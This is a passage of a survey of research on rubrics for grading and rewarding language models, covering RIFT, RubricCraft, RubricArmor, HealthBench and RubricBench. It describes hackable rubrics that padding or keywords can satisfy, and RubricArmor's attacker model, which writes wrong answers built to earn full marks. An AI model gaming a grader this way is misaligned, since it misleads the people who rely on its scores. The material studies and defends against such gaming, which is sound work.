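Yazdani and colleagues tested for dependence between criteria, using 48 answers to each prompt. The estimated quality accounted for 73% to 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs. The remaining dependence was mostly among similarly worded criteria. Among pairs of these criteria, 14% to 24% were more redundant than the model allows, compared with 10% to 12% expected by chance.

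The assumption that a rubric measures a single quality looks weaker. When the team split each rubric at random and ranked the same answers with each half, the two rankings had a Kendall correlation of only 0.25 to 0.28 under RRT, where 1 is perfect agreement. Ordinary weighted sums did no better, at 0.12 to 0.27. Short half-rubrics give noisy rankings, but many requests also involve several qualities that needn't go together, such as accuracy and tact. If most criteria concern accuracy, a lone criterion about tact will correlate weakly with the rest and get a low discrimination value (*a*), however much the user cares about tact. The score then underrepresents tact even though the criterion is still in the rubric, a problem called construct underrepresentation.

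A criterion tied to an irrelevant trait can get too much weight. In the earlier two-trait example, the question about German politics correlated 0.72 with language ability and the pure language question 0.60. On RRT's curve, a correlation of r corresponds to a discrimination of a = r/√(1 − r²), or 1.04 for the politics question and 0.75 for the pure language question. The politics question's maximum information is nearly twice as high, so weighting by information would increase the distortion, as Masters warned. If most of the criteria drew on political knowledge, the fitted θ would move towards it, as a total score would.

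Repeated criteria alone can cause this. Suppose a rubric has five criteria that each correlate 0.6 with true quality, so each should have an a of 0.75. Three of them reword one requirement and correlate 0.9 with one another, while every other pair correlates 0.36. Fitting a single trait by least squares gives each of the three repeats an a of about 2.8 and each of the other two about 0.45. If a is used as the weight, the repeated requirement gets 90% of the total, compared with 60% under equal weights and a third if the repeats were removed.

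This problem is familiar from reading exams, where answers to questions about the same passage tend to be right or wrong together. *Item Parameter Recovery for the Two-Parameter Testlet Model with Different Estimation Methods* (2018) notes that ignoring this connection biases the estimates and makes a test look more reliable than it is. One remedy, described in *Item Response Theory* (2021), is to add an extra trait to the model for each cluster of related questions. Recursive Rubric Decomposition takes a simpler approach and lowers the weights of correlated criteria, whereas a single-trait model tends to raise them.

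The model worked under better conditions with Schmidt and colleagues' rubric for search results, which applied the same five criteria to every query. This let the team estimate a and b from 486,750 verdicts. Verdicts on different criteria had an average correlation of 0.60, which fell to 0.12 after accounting for estimated quality. Forty-six people also graded documents without seeing the scores. Putting all queries on one scale raised the correlation between a query's average score and its average human grade from 0.54 to 0.80. Most generated criteria apply to a single prompt, so each has far fewer verdicts to estimate from.

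### How well anyone can estimate discrimination

A developer with few verdicts might try to predict a criterion's discrimination from its wording, as RRT's network does. Yazdani and colleagues checked the network's predictions of difficulty, which had a rank correlation of 0.38 to 0.48 with the observed values.

Discrimination is very hard to predict for exam questions. *LLMs Struggle to Measure What Distinguishes Students of Different Proficiency Levels* tested 42 models, with four prompts each, on 793 reading questions from Cambridge English exams. Among questions at the same level, the median correlation between predicted and measured discrimination was 0.012, and the best of the 168 combinations reached 0.172. When three of the models were given examples with known values, they learned the usual range but not which questions discriminate better. Text models trained on the measured values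 did no better within a level. RRT's network, however, has the advantage of training on verdicts about the same kind of answers it will score.

Having the models answer the questions worked better, giving the correlation of 0.231 reported earlier, but only because the pool contained many different models. Telling a model to act as a weak, average or strong student barely changed its accuracy. When the researchers used four prompts with a single model, the average correlation was −0.006. A developer therefore can't get the needed variety of answers by asking one model to play several roles.

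Even a correlation of 0.231 has some value for finding bad questions. Reviewing the fifth of questions with the lowest estimates would catch 41% of those that discriminated poorly among students, twice as many as reviewing a random fifth. The method becomes much more reliable with more test-takers. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) fitted an extended version of the model to 114 AI models' answers on seven benchmarks to find questions on which stronger models were less likely to match the official answer. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong labels, judging by a reference that GPT-5.4 compiled from several strong models' opinions. Ranking questions by low a in the plain two-parameter model gave 72.5%. Flagging questions is also safer than weighting them by discrimination, because a person can check a flagged question before removing it.

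Like D, estimates of a depend on how much the answers differ. RRT and *CalibratedRubric* measure quality in units of its assumed spread among the answers. If the real spread halves, the same criterion's a halves and its maximum information falls to a quarter of its previous value, even though its wording and the verifier are unchanged.

Measures of agreement between verifiers have the same weakness. Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, had six model configurations answer 24 open-ended questions from Taiwanese national exams and grade one another's answers. Lin measured agreement with the intraclass correlation, which is roughly

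variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from grading)

The correlation was 0.466 on six questions whose examiners had published no rubric, and at most a reference answer. On the other questions it was 0.94 to 0.98. Graders disagreed about as much on those six questions as on questions with detailed rubrics. The gap between the highest and lowest grade for the same answer averaged 8% of full marks on the six, and about 9% on questions with detailed rubrics. But the answers' average scores varied much less on the six questions, with a standard deviation of 0.043, compared with 0.22 to 0.28 on the others. With the same grading noise and a standard deviation of 0.22, the correlation on the six would have been about 0.96.

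*Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* found a similar effect in a simulation of internal consistency, a measure of how well the items on a checklist agree with one another. With the verifier's error rate fixed at 4.72%, the coefficient ranged from 0.01 to 0.68 depending on how much the answers varied. On a set of real verdicts, it was 0.522 for the verifier and 0.523 for the correct labels. The paper recommends always reporting the verifier's coefficient with the one for the correct labels, since a low value may come entirely from the answers.

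Lin also removed parts of the rubric while keeping the questions and answers the same. With the official answer but not the detailed criteria, the correlation was 0.888, about the same as the 0.880 with the full rubric. With neither, it fell to 0.628. On the essays, the six configurations' average scores differed by no more than 4% of full marks, whatever guidance the graders had. No human graded the essays, so it is unclear whether they were about equally good or the graders couldn't tell them apart.

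## RIFT and RubricCraft: finding criteria that demand too much or too little

Statistics on verdicts can show that a criterion is easy to meet, noisy or repetitive, but not whether a good answer had to meet it. Somebody has to judge that against the request, and several teams tried to make that judgement systematic in 2026. *RIFT*, short for "rubric failure mode taxonomy", classifies the ways a rubric can fail (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026). Most of the team works at the data company Snorkel AI.

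### What counts as demanding too much

RIFT defines a criterion as over-constraining if it is stricter than what the user asked for or reasonably implied, so that it predictably penalises good answers. Such a criterion may require one tool, library, method, structure or format when others would work as well. It may also require false precision, as in RubricHub's rubric, which called for exactly seven course activities.

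One of RIFT's examples is a rubric for a haiku about winter that gives half its points for five academic citations and the other half for a reference list in APA style. A sound rubric for a Python program that reads CSV files (tables stored as plain text) rewards correct parsing and handling of commas inside quotation marks, but doesn't require a particular library.

A strict criterion is fair when it enforces something the user asked for. If a user wants data with two named fields and nothing else, a criterion can require exactly those fields. It can also enforce an instruction from earlier in the conversation, which a rubric writer who sees only the last message would miss. A prompt can contain many such requirements. In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond*, Mehta, Panavas and colleagues (2026) had experts write prompts with so many conditions that each rubric has 10 to 40 criteria. In June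 2026, the best model on their leaderboard met every criterion on only 40.4% of the prompts.

The literal wording of a request can mislead, though. In one of Mehta and colleagues' examples, a user asks for help improving their Spanish while fluently summarising an economics article in Spanish. A rubric based only on the literal request would reward lists of beginners' vocabulary. Their rubric writers therefore read several answers and restate what the user wants, and why, before writing any criteria.

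People find it harder to recognise that a rubric is too strict than that it discriminates poorly. For RIFT's first version, three experts labelled each of 85 rubrics. In the final round, pairs of experts agreed 93.3% of the time on whether a rubric failed to separate answers of different quality. They agreed only 80.0% of the time on whether it graded the wrong thing or was too strict, the lowest figure for any failure. Qi and colleagues attribute this to the experts' different thresholds for strictness.

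Human writers make the mistake too. The experts found misaligned or overly strict criteria in 63.2% of human-written rubrics but only 20.0% of generated ones. These percentages are consistent with a sample of just 19 human-written and 30 generated rubrics, and the label doesn't separate criteria that were too strict from those that graded the wrong thing. Zhang and colleagues, who built RubricBench, found the opposite pattern when they rated individual criteria, giving the lowest rating for necessity to 17.9% of generated criteria and 7.7% of human-written ones.

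### How the list of failures changed

The first version of RIFT had eight failures. A revised version from October 2026 has nine.

| Failure | Meaning | First version | Revised version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subjective | Uses words such as "clear" without explaining them | yes | yes |
| Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one criterion | yes | yes |
| Ungrounded | Demands a factual check without saying against what | yes | yes |
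| Misaligned | Grades something the task didn't ask for | joint label | yes |
| Rigid | Allows only one of several good ways to do the task | joint label | yes |
| Missing criteria | Leaves a requirement unchecked | yes | yes |
| Hackable | Lets padding or keywords earn full marks | yes | yes |
| Redundant | Scores the same requirement twice | yes | yes |
| Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | yes | no |
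| Miscalibrated weighting | Gives the wrong criteria the most weight | no | yes |

The first version counted low signal among the failures of "consequential validity", so it treated weak discrimination as itself a validity failure. This is defensible when the answers differ in quality, because a rubric that scores them alike must be overlooking something. But one listed sign of low signal was that any answer on the topic would meet the criteria, which is also true of some essential requirements. Under the revised list, a rubric isn't faulty merely because every answer passes it.

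Separating rigid from misaligned criteria also makes sense, because a rigid criterion contains a sound requirement and needs loosening, while a misaligned one needs replacing. The haiku rubric is misaligned rather than rigid, since no poem needs citations in any format.

An early test suggested that score statistics are little help in detecting either fault. Qi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 read 50 rubrics and look for each failure, then compared its labels with the experts'. For misaligned or rigid rubrics, its F1 was 0.75. They also tried to detect the fault from how much a rubric's scores varied between answers (0.56) and from how often judges agreed when using the rubric (0.55). Judging by how common the fault was in the sample, labelling every rubric as faulty would have scored about 0.54. A demand for APA references is easy to apply consistently and can spread scores widely, so neither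 statistic reveals the fault.

### The content validity ratio

The revised RIFT uses a measure that ignores answers altogether. A panel of judges reads the task and decides whether each criterion is essential for it. If n of N judges say yes, the criterion's *content validity ratio* is

ratio = (n − N/2) / (N/2)

The ratio runs from −1, when no judge thinks the criterion is essential, to 1, when all do, and is zero when half do. With five judges, each "essential" vote raises it by 0.4.

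Suppose five judges read the tenant's request for an email about the boiler. The votes below are invented, and the last column repeats the discrimination index from the original example.

| Criterion | Judges who call it essential | Ratio | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the boiler failed | 5 | 1.0 | 0 |
| Gives the date of the failure | 4 | 0.6 | 0.5 |
| Cites a housing statute | 1 | −0.6 | 1 |

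The ratio ranks the criteria in the opposite order to D. The rubric's average ratio is 0.33. If the second criterion instead required the date to appear in the first sentence, in the form 04/11/2026, perhaps only one judge would call it essential. Its ratio would fall to −0.6 and the average to −0.07.

### Planting defects in expert rubrics

To test such measures, Qi and colleagues planted 720 known defects in 60 expert rubrics. The rubrics were for tasks from GDPval, a set of professional assignments such as reviewing ambulance records, and Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. For most defects, a model rewrote some of the criteria. To make a criterion rigid, for example, the model had to make it demand one exact phrasing, format, order, length or method where the task allowed many. In the main test, the changes affected about half of each rubric.

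Three kinds of defect sharply lowered the average ratio. The table shows these changes, in standard deviations, and the change in how relevant the criteria seemed to the task.

| Planted defect | Change in average ratio | Change in average relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Hackable | −2.83 | −1.94 |
| Rigid | −2.04 | −0.38 |
| Misaligned | −1.85 | −0.59 |

Rigid criteria stayed almost as relevant as before, because requiring the date in a particular format still concerns the date, but they were mostly no longer essential. A check that only tests whether a criterion relates to the user's objectives, like the one in *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment*, would therefore probably miss many of them.

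The ratio also fell further as more criteria became rigid. On 15 of the tasks, the team made roughly a quarter, a half and three quarters of the criteria rigid. Each additional tenth of the criteria made rigid lowered the average ratio by about 0.14. The fall was steeper for GDPval than for Terminal-Bench, perhaps because command-line tasks often do require exact file names and formats, so a strict criterion is more likely to look necessary.

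The team then used all its measurements together and correctly identified the planted defect 75.0% of the time. A model that only read the rubric was right 56.7% of the time. The comparison is uneven because the first method also had the measurements for the undamaged original. That makes a missing criterion easy to spot, since the damaged rubric is shorter. A developer with a newly generated rubric has no clean original, so 75.0% is too optimistic for ordinary use. Even the ratio overlaps between clean and damaged rubrics. In about 15% of random pairings of a rigid rubric with a clean one, the rigid rubric had the higher average ratio.

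The method often confused rigid criteria with misaligned ones. Both lower the ratio by a similar amount, and the clearest difference was a modest rise in irrelevant content for misaligned rubrics. The confusion does little harm if a developer only wants to know which criteria to review, but an automatic repair could loosen a criterion that it should have removed.

### Simulated experts

GPT-5.5 simulates the whole panel in these experiments. It first reads the task, without the rubric, and invents five one-line profiles. For the ambulance records, these were a medical director, a senior paramedic, a heart specialist, a compliance officer and a documentation auditor. The model then plays all five, with instructions that differ only in the profile.

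Five votes from one model provide less evidence than five votes from different people, because casting the model as a "heart specialist" rather than an "auditor" adds no knowledge of cardiology. Role-playing also added little variety in the research on reading questions. A second panel of two Claude models and a Gemini model reproduced the fall in the ratio for all three defects. For rigid criteria, the fall was 1.89 standard deviations, compared with 2.04 in the first panel. The result therefore doesn't depend on GPT-5.5, though all these models could reflect the same assumptions about what a profession considers essential.

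The planted defects are also unusually blatant. The model that wrote them was told to make each criterion "unjustifiably rigid", whereas a real rubric writer usually has some reason for a strict criterion. The requirement for O(n) code would be harder for a panel to judge, since programmers care about speed.

Qi and colleagues also compared the panel's votes with the weights in expert rubrics. In 10 of 48 rubrics, criteria that the panel considered less essential tended to get more weight. This could mean that the experts chose poor weights, or that they understood the task better than a simulated panel. It would take a real panel to determine which. Either way, expert weights are worth checking before they are used in a reward.

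### RubricCraft: reading a rubric against several attempts

*RubricCraft* (Hasanbeig, Gupta and colleagues, October 2026) argues that nobody can validate a rubric just by reading it. A criterion is unfair if it fails attempts that do what the task asked, so the best way to detect unfairness is to look at attempts. The system, developed at Microsoft, has AI agents attempt a task in different ways, grades every attempt against every criterion, and looks for faults in the rubric.

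RIFT and RubricCraft use an invented task to explain how criteria can demand too much or too little. A user with a sales workbook asks for a Total column on the Q3 sheet and wants the other sheets left unchanged. The first attempt puts a sum formula in each row. The second calculates the same totals and pastes them in as plain numbers. The third uses formulas but also restyles a header on another sheet.

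| Criterion | Formulas | Pasted numbers | Formulas and a restyled header |
|---|---|---|---|
| The Q3 sheet has a column labelled Total | met | met | met |
| Each total equals the sum of its row | met | met | met |
| No other sheet is modified | met | met | depends on the judge |

Comparing the rubric with the attempts reveals two problems. The rubric gives the first two attempts the same score, although only the one with formulas will update if a sales figure changes. The third criterion doesn't specify whether restyling counts as a modification, so the result depends on who applies it.

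RubricCraft looks for four defects:

- An *unfair* criterion fails attempts that do what the user wanted.
- An *incomplete* rubric ignores an important difference between attempts, such as formulas against pasted numbers.
- A *non-discriminative* criterion gets the same verdict on every attempt.
- A *non-checkable* criterion can't be decided from the evidence, like the one about modified sheets.

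Hasanbeig and colleagues treat identical verdicts only as a reason to look more closely, because every attempt may legitimately satisfy a necessary safety requirement. In their own example, RubricCraft merges the first two criteria because they agree on all three attempts, even though a column with correct totals and the wrong label would meet one and fail the other. RIFT would class the merged criterion as non-atomic, because it gives no credit for meeting only one of the two original criteria.

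### How the same difference can add a demand or expose one

RubricCraft would turn the difference between formulas and pasted numbers into a new criterion, much as RubricHub's difficulty evolution does. The user never mentioned formulas, but requiring them is still reasonable because people usually expect totals in a spreadsheet to update. A user who wanted a fixed record of the quarter might prefer the pasted numbers, though.

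Now suppose the new criterion requires the SUM function. A fourth attempt adds the cells with plus signs, so its totals are correct and update properly, yet it fails. This failure shows that the criterion is over-constrained, which nobody could see from the attempts while every one with formulas used SUM. The criterion should require live formulas, whether or not they use SUM.

The landlord example works the same way. The statute criterion had the highest possible D, yet it failed an email that did everything the tenant asked. Someone checking only for separation would miss that unfairness. RubricCraft therefore re-examines the evidence behind failing verdicts to decide whether the attempt or the criterion is at fault. Tkachenko and colleagues ask a similar question in Rubricon, but about hypothetical valid routes that a model has to generate.

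The method depends on varied attempts, because attempts from similar models may all use SUM or all cite a statute. RubricCraft therefore chooses models and settings to produce different behaviour, even if this lowers the quality of the attempts somewhat.

### What RubricCraft's results show

Hasanbeig and colleagues tested the rubrics on 259 tasks from SpreadsheetBench v2. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 each produced a workbook for every task. The benchmark's checker compares cells with a reference workbook. The team counted an output as wrong if fewer than 80% of the cells that needed changing matched the reference.

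RubricCraft's rubrics passed 29.5% of the wrong outputs. Rubrics that GPT-5.6 Sol wrote from a simple prompt passed 42.6%, although they were nearly five times as long. RubricCraft's rubrics also failed none of the 190 outputs that the checker accepted, while the simple-prompt rubrics failed 2.6%. RubricCraft's rubrics were therefore less likely to demand too much or too little.

Greater separation between models again did not mean greater accuracy. The best and worst models' average scores differed by 10.2 points with the simple rubrics and 4.9 with RubricCraft. But when two outputs for the same task clearly differed in correctness, the simple rubrics gave them equal scores or ranked the less correct one higher 53.9% of the time, compared with 34.1% for RubricCraft.

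These headline results are weak evidence about whether comparing attempts helps, because the rubrics in that test were based on only one attempt per task. RubricCraft's rubric writer also had a carefully designed prompt and access to the differences between the reference workbook and the original. Another test, which graded GPT-6 Astra's outputs three times, separates the effect of writing the rubrics from the effect of repairing them.

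| Rubric | Wrong outputs passed |
|---|---|
| Simple prompt | 47.3% |
| RubricCraft before any repair | 32.7% |
| Repaired with one attempt | 32.1% |
| Repaired with attempts from three models | 40.6% |

Nearly all the improvement was present before any repair, and much of it may come from information in a reference answer, as with *Rubrics as Rewards*. Repairing the rubrics using three models' attempts seems to have made them worse.

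That last figure is partly misleading because the reference workbooks contain errors. Comparing three models led to 20 repairs on tasks where a single attempt had revealed no problem. AI reviewers audited 19 of these repairs and judged 11 helpful, 4 harmful and 4 neutral. They also found the reference wrong on 11 of the 19 tasks, so some of the "wrong" outputs that the repaired rubrics passed were probably right.

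Some of the harmful repairs, however, made the rubric accept a mistake that all three models had made. Every attempt might fail a criterion because the criterion is unfair or because the models all made the same mistake. The number of failures can't distinguish the two, and the AI reviewers might share the models' misunderstanding.

### A checker that was too strict

A program can be too strict as easily as a rubric can. One task asked for a thorough audit of a workbook about a company takeover, including replacing fixed values that should be formulas. The reference workbook had an interest rate of 0.053 typed into a cell. A model instead linked the cell to another sheet, where a formula added 0.018 and 0.035. The value was the same, and the user had asked for this kind of edit.

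The benchmark's checker counted the cell as a mismatch. It accepted all 21 cells that needed correcting but failed the workbook because 46 of the 4,436 cells meant to stay unchanged were different. RubricCraft's rubric explicitly allowed equivalent links and gave the workbook full marks. The example shows only that this one cell was harmless, and the workbook would have failed the checker even if that cell had matched. Still, the checker failed all 37 outputs whose only differences were in cells that the task hadn't asked to change, while RubricCraft's rubrics failed only one of them.

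### RubricArmor: wrong answers that pass

The opposite error is a rubric that a bad answer can satisfy. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang et al., 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names Paris as the capital of France but places it in Asia. A rubric that checks only the name gives this answer full marks because it is missing a criterion that would catch the mistake. In the paper's second example, the criterion is too loose. It asks for a definition of convergence but doesn't say what the definition must contain, so a wrong one passes.

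Their system, RubricArmor, also from October 2026, searches for such answers before training begins:

1. An attacker writes an answer that should meet every criterion but fail the task, and describes what is wrong with it.
2. A verifier checks that the answer really gets full marks.
3. A quality judge, who doesn't see the rubric, checks that the fault is present and serious.
4. A repair agent revises the rubric so that the answer loses marks.
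5. The verifier grades the answer again, and a reviewer checks that the change follows from the task and still allows other correct answers.

The cycle runs up to seven times and stops early after three rounds without an accepted change. Rubricon's negative probing also writes bad answers that pass, but RubricArmor confirms each fault before changing anything and then tests the repair.

On nine sets of answer pairs, RubricArmor's rubrics averaged 77.1% preference accuracy. Rubrics that the same model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, wrote directly from the request reached 70.1%, and the best competitor, the method from *Chasing the Tail*, reached 74.0%. Most of RubricArmor's gain came from better criteria, since its rubrics grew only from 4.4 to 4.7 criteria on JudgeBench.

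Part of the gain may come from solving the problem more carefully. Each criterion has to contain the facts needed to judge it, so a rubric for a mathematics question usually has to include the answer. Several rounds of attack and repair give a weak model more chances to find the answer. That would explain why accuracy on JudgeBench rose from 62.1% to 73.6% with Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite but only from 85.4% to 86.3% with the stronger GLM-5.1. Including the answer also means that a mistaken solution could become a criterion that fails every correct answer.

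In one variation, the attacker described possible faults without confirming them by writing an answer that contained them, and average accuracy fell to 71.7%. On a set of difficult chat requests, accuracy was 69.1%, compared with 74.7% for rubrics with no repair. Yang and colleagues suspect that repairs for imagined faults penalise valid answers, so closing loopholes without checking that they exist can over-constrain a rubric.

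The same model serves as the attacker, the quality judge and the reviewer, so faults it can't recognise will remain. Estimates of how often a rubric can be fooled also depend heavily on the judge. When *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) kept the rubrics, answers and scores fixed and changed only the set-up that confirmed the faults, the estimate ranged from 33% to 76%.

Yang and colleagues also trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 real user requests. RubricArmor's rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, usually by a small margin. With Qwen2.5-7B, the model trained on rubrics from *Chasing the Tail* scored slightly higher on ordinary Arena-Hard (both round to 56.7), but the RubricArmor model led 56.6 to 55.0 when the scores controlled for style. This is encouraging because a model that had only learned to write longer or more heavily formatted answers would probably have done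 worse with that control.

### Why making every criterion looser doesn't help

Despite the haiku and SUM function examples, not all criteria should be made more lenient. Many strict criteria come directly from the user, and RubricArmor's examples show how loose criteria can accept wrong answers. IFEval checks features such as word counts and forbidden letters, and Mehta and colleagues point out that a model can pass with nonsense as long as it avoids commas and the letter "c".

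Vague wording can also make a criterion too strict. In one of Mehta and colleagues' rubrics, a criterion told a poem to "avoid alliteration", and the verifier failed a poem for the words "his heart". The experts made the criterion more precise and less strict by defining alliteration as the repetition of stressed consonants at the start of words. For the user's sheets, the criterion "no other sheet is modified" would benefit from a similar clarification of whether formatting changes count.

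A developer who tried to remove strictness by maximising the content validity ratio could also damage a rubric, because a few vague criteria that judges agree on could score very well. When Qi and colleagues added vague words such as "appropriate" to criteria, or removed the facts needed to check them, the ratio showed no comparable fall. Five judges would probably all agree, for example, that an email to a landlord must be appropriate. Deleting a criterion also has little effect on the ratio, because the remaining criteria look as essential as before.

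Testing each criterion in both directions is safer. Mehta and colleagues have experts mark an answer by hand, check that the verifier agrees, then edit the answer so that the correct verdict changes and check that the verifier's verdict changes too. To detect over-constraint, the test also needs an answer that does the task in another valid way. The landlord rubric, for example, should pass an email that cites no statute and fail one that cites the statute but never mentions the boiler. Choosing such answers requires someone who can tell a valid alternative from a mistake, which is hardest when every available model makes the same mistake.

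## HealthBench and RubricBench: comparing generated rubrics with those of experts

It usually takes an expert to tell a valid alternative from a mistake, so researchers often judge a generated rubric by how closely it follows an expert's. Many of these comparisons, including some that tested Rubricon and ReVeR, take their expert rubrics from HealthBench and RubricBench.

### The physicians' criteria

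OpenAI's HealthBench consists of 5,000 conversations about health, and a model has to write the next reply in each. *ClinConsensus* (2026) notes that models generated most of the conversations. According to *Medmarks* (2026), 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote 48,562 criteria for judging the replies. The median conversation has 11 criteria. Most criteria apply to a single conversation, but 34 of them, on critical behaviours such as referring emergencies, recur across thousands of conversations.

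Criteria for faults carry negative points, as in Rao and Callison-Burch's formula. *RubricRAG* reprints the rubric for a question from a woman in labour at a rural health post with no surgical unit, who asks what to do if there are complications. Nine criteria worth 75 points reward advice such as arranging transport with the staff and knowing the warning signs. Five more each deduct 10 points for faults such as advising someone to pull hard on the baby's head. A reply that earned 60 points but included that advice would score (60 − 10)/75, or 0.67.

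The rubric reflects the setting well, with five of its 14 criteria concerning getting her to a better-equipped facility. But the same sentence could trigger two opposing criteria. One gives 7 points for saying that "light pressure" may help in prolonged labour, and the other takes away 10 for recommending light abdominal pressure to stimulate contractions.

Physicians also disagree about whether replies meet the criteria. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench*, Borgohain and Mariathas (2026) analysed 60,896 verdicts on the 34 shared criteria and found that physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Most cases had only two graders. Differences in how strict individual physicians were explained just 2.4% of the variation in verdicts. Missing context or ambiguous phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of a split, while genuine medical uncertainty made no difference.

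These figures cover verdicts on agreed criteria, not how often two physicians would write the same criteria for the same conversation. That makes it hard to know how much a good generated rubric should overlap with a physician's.

### RubricBench's gap

To build RubricBench, Zhang and colleagues selected 1,147 difficult answer pairs from existing preference datasets. They looked for pairs in which the worse answer was polished, requests with several requirements, and cases where judge models reasoned badly. Two annotators independently wrote a rubric from each request alone, and a senior reviewer merged the two and removed anything subjective or inessential. Most of the final rubrics had four to six yes/no criteria. Some criteria covered needs the request didn't state, such as rest breaks on a walking tour for elderly people.

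Seven models then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had generated themselves, and with the human rubric. The table shows preference accuracy for five of them.

| Judge | No rubric | Own rubric | Human rubric | Gap between rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
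| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

The gap between human and generated rubrics is about 27 points for most judges, and neither stronger judges nor people close it. On 100 of the pairs, human judges chose the preferred answer 92% of the time with human rubrics and 61% of the time with rubrics written by Gemini. The gap therefore comes mainly from the generated criteria rather than from how judges apply them.

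Generating more criteria didn't improve accuracy. GPT-4o-mini's accuracy was 48.0% with four sampled rubrics and 46.8% with 32. Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy was 75.4% with just two randomly chosen human criteria per request, compared with 58.0% with its own full rubric.

In one example, a user asked for Java code to convert SQL queries into MongoDB queries in "all the cases", which isn't realistic. The human rubric required the answer to say so and to state which cases it covered. The generated rubric left out this criterion and instead required full coverage. It also over-constrained the answer by requiring a particular software library. It favoured an answer that falsely claimed to handle every case.

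The gap was widest on safety, where generated rubrics gave an accuracy of 25–39%, compared with 89–95% for human rubrics. When a user requested a fetishistic description of a real singer, the human rubric required a refusal, while the generated one required the details requested. The request doesn't mention refusal, so a model that turns its wording into a checklist will reward compliance.

Generated criteria were unnecessary more often than human-written ones, and they were also more often extremely rigid (12.8% against 7.7%, as rated by a model). Strictness correlated more strongly with necessity in the human rubrics (0.31) than in the generated ones (0.13).

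The gap is probably smaller on ordinary requests, because Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead models. DeepSeek's accuracy without a rubric was well below the 50% expected from guessing. The human rubrics were also selected to some extent for discrimination, because reviewers tested them on other model answers to check that they separated good from bad.

### Resemblance to expert criteria

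An obvious remedy is to make generated criteria resemble the experts'. *RubricRAG* tested several ways of doing this with Qwen3-14B as the rubric writer. Its namesake method finds similar requests that already have expert rubrics and shows those rubrics to the model as examples. Alternatives included showing random examples, fine-tuning on expert rubrics, and GRPO with a reward based largely on similarity to expert rubrics.

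The table shows results for 300 HealthBench requests. ROUGE-L measures word overlap by counting the words that two texts share in the same order. A small model rated similarity of meaning. The last column shows the rank correlation between physicians' replies' scores under the generated rubrics and their scores under the expert rubrics.

| How the model wrote rubrics | Word overlap | Similarity of meaning | Correlation of scores |
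|---|---|---|---|
| From the request alone | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| With random examples | 0.237 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| After fine-tuning | 0.253 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| After GRPO | 0.248 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| With examples from similar requests | 0.269 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

GRPO made the criteria more similar to the experts' on both measures, yet the resulting scores agreed with the experts' less than those of any other method. Fine-tuning reproduced more of the experts' wording than random examples did, but the scores were no better. Similarity is still informative, since the method with the highest similarity also had the highest correlation, but it doesn't guarantee agreement with the experts' scores. Training a model to increase similarity can fail in much the same way as training it for discrimination.

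One reason is that two criteria can be about the same thing and still lead to different verdicts. Most matchers would rate "mentions warning signs" and "mentions heavy bleeding and prolonged labour" as similar, but a vague reply passes only the first. This problem also affects ReVeR's fidelity scores.

### Models that agree mainly with themselves

In *Learning to Judge*, Siro, Aliannejadi and Aliannejadi (2026) used the GER-Eval framework to test whether models share a standard of their own, even if they don't reproduce experts' criteria. Five models, including GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, each wrote criteria for chat, dialogue, news summaries and biomedical summaries, then scored existing outputs.

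Each model scored the outputs with its own criteria twice, once with worked examples in the prompt and once without. The two sets of scores were fairly consistent, with correlations of 0.57 to 0.95 on the first three tasks, but only 0.25 to 0.71 on biomedical summaries.

Agreement between models depended on the task. When different models applied Llama's criteria to dialogue, the intraclass correlation was 0.73 to 0.81, but on biomedical summaries it was −0.02 to 0.19. Llama's scores for these summaries on its own accuracy criterion were almost unrelated to the other models' scores (correlations of −0.11 to 0.08).

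Some of this drop may occur because the summaries differed little in quality, as with some of Lin's exam answers. But a criterion such as "accuracy" also makes each model rely on its own knowledge of the facts. Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *When Rubrics Fail* that three verifiers differed greatly in how well they spotted false medical answers when they used a generic rubric, and much less when the criteria stated the facts to check. So consistent self-scoring is poor evidence of validity.

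### Editing an answer to test a rubric

A developer needs to know whether an answer that improves by the generated rubric's standard also improves by the expert's, and comparing the rubrics' wording or scores doesn't show this. To test it, Skalnes, Price and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Rubric Generation with Interventional Transfer*, had a model edit an answer as little as possible so that it passed, or failed, every criterion in one rubric. A verifier then checked the edited answer against the other rubric.

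When the edit makes the answer pass the generated rubric, the measure is

gain = (expert criteria met after the edit − expert criteria met before) / expert criteria not met before

When the edit makes the answer fail the generated rubric, it is

loss = (expert criteria met before the edit − expert criteria met after) / expert criteria met before

Each measure compares the net change with the largest possible change. Skalnes and colleagues also swap the rubrics' roles, editing the answer to suit the expert rubric and measuring the effect on its score under the generated one.

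Suppose an expert rubric for the tenant's email has five criteria, and a generated rubric requires the email to mention the boiler's failure, its date and a housing statute, and to have a subject line.

| Expert criterion | Original email | Edited to pass the generated rubric | Edited to fail it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports that the boiler failed | met | met | not met |
| Gives the date of the failure | met | met | not met |
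| Asks for a repair | met | met | met |
| Says when someone will be at home | not met | not met | not met |
| Gives a phone number | not met | not met | not met |

The email needs only a statute and a subject line to pass the generated rubric. Neither helps with the two unmet expert criteria, so the gain is (3 − 3)/2 = 0. The email has to leave out any mention of the failure and the date to fail the generated rubric, so the loss is (3 − 1)/3 = 67%.

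### The asymmetry

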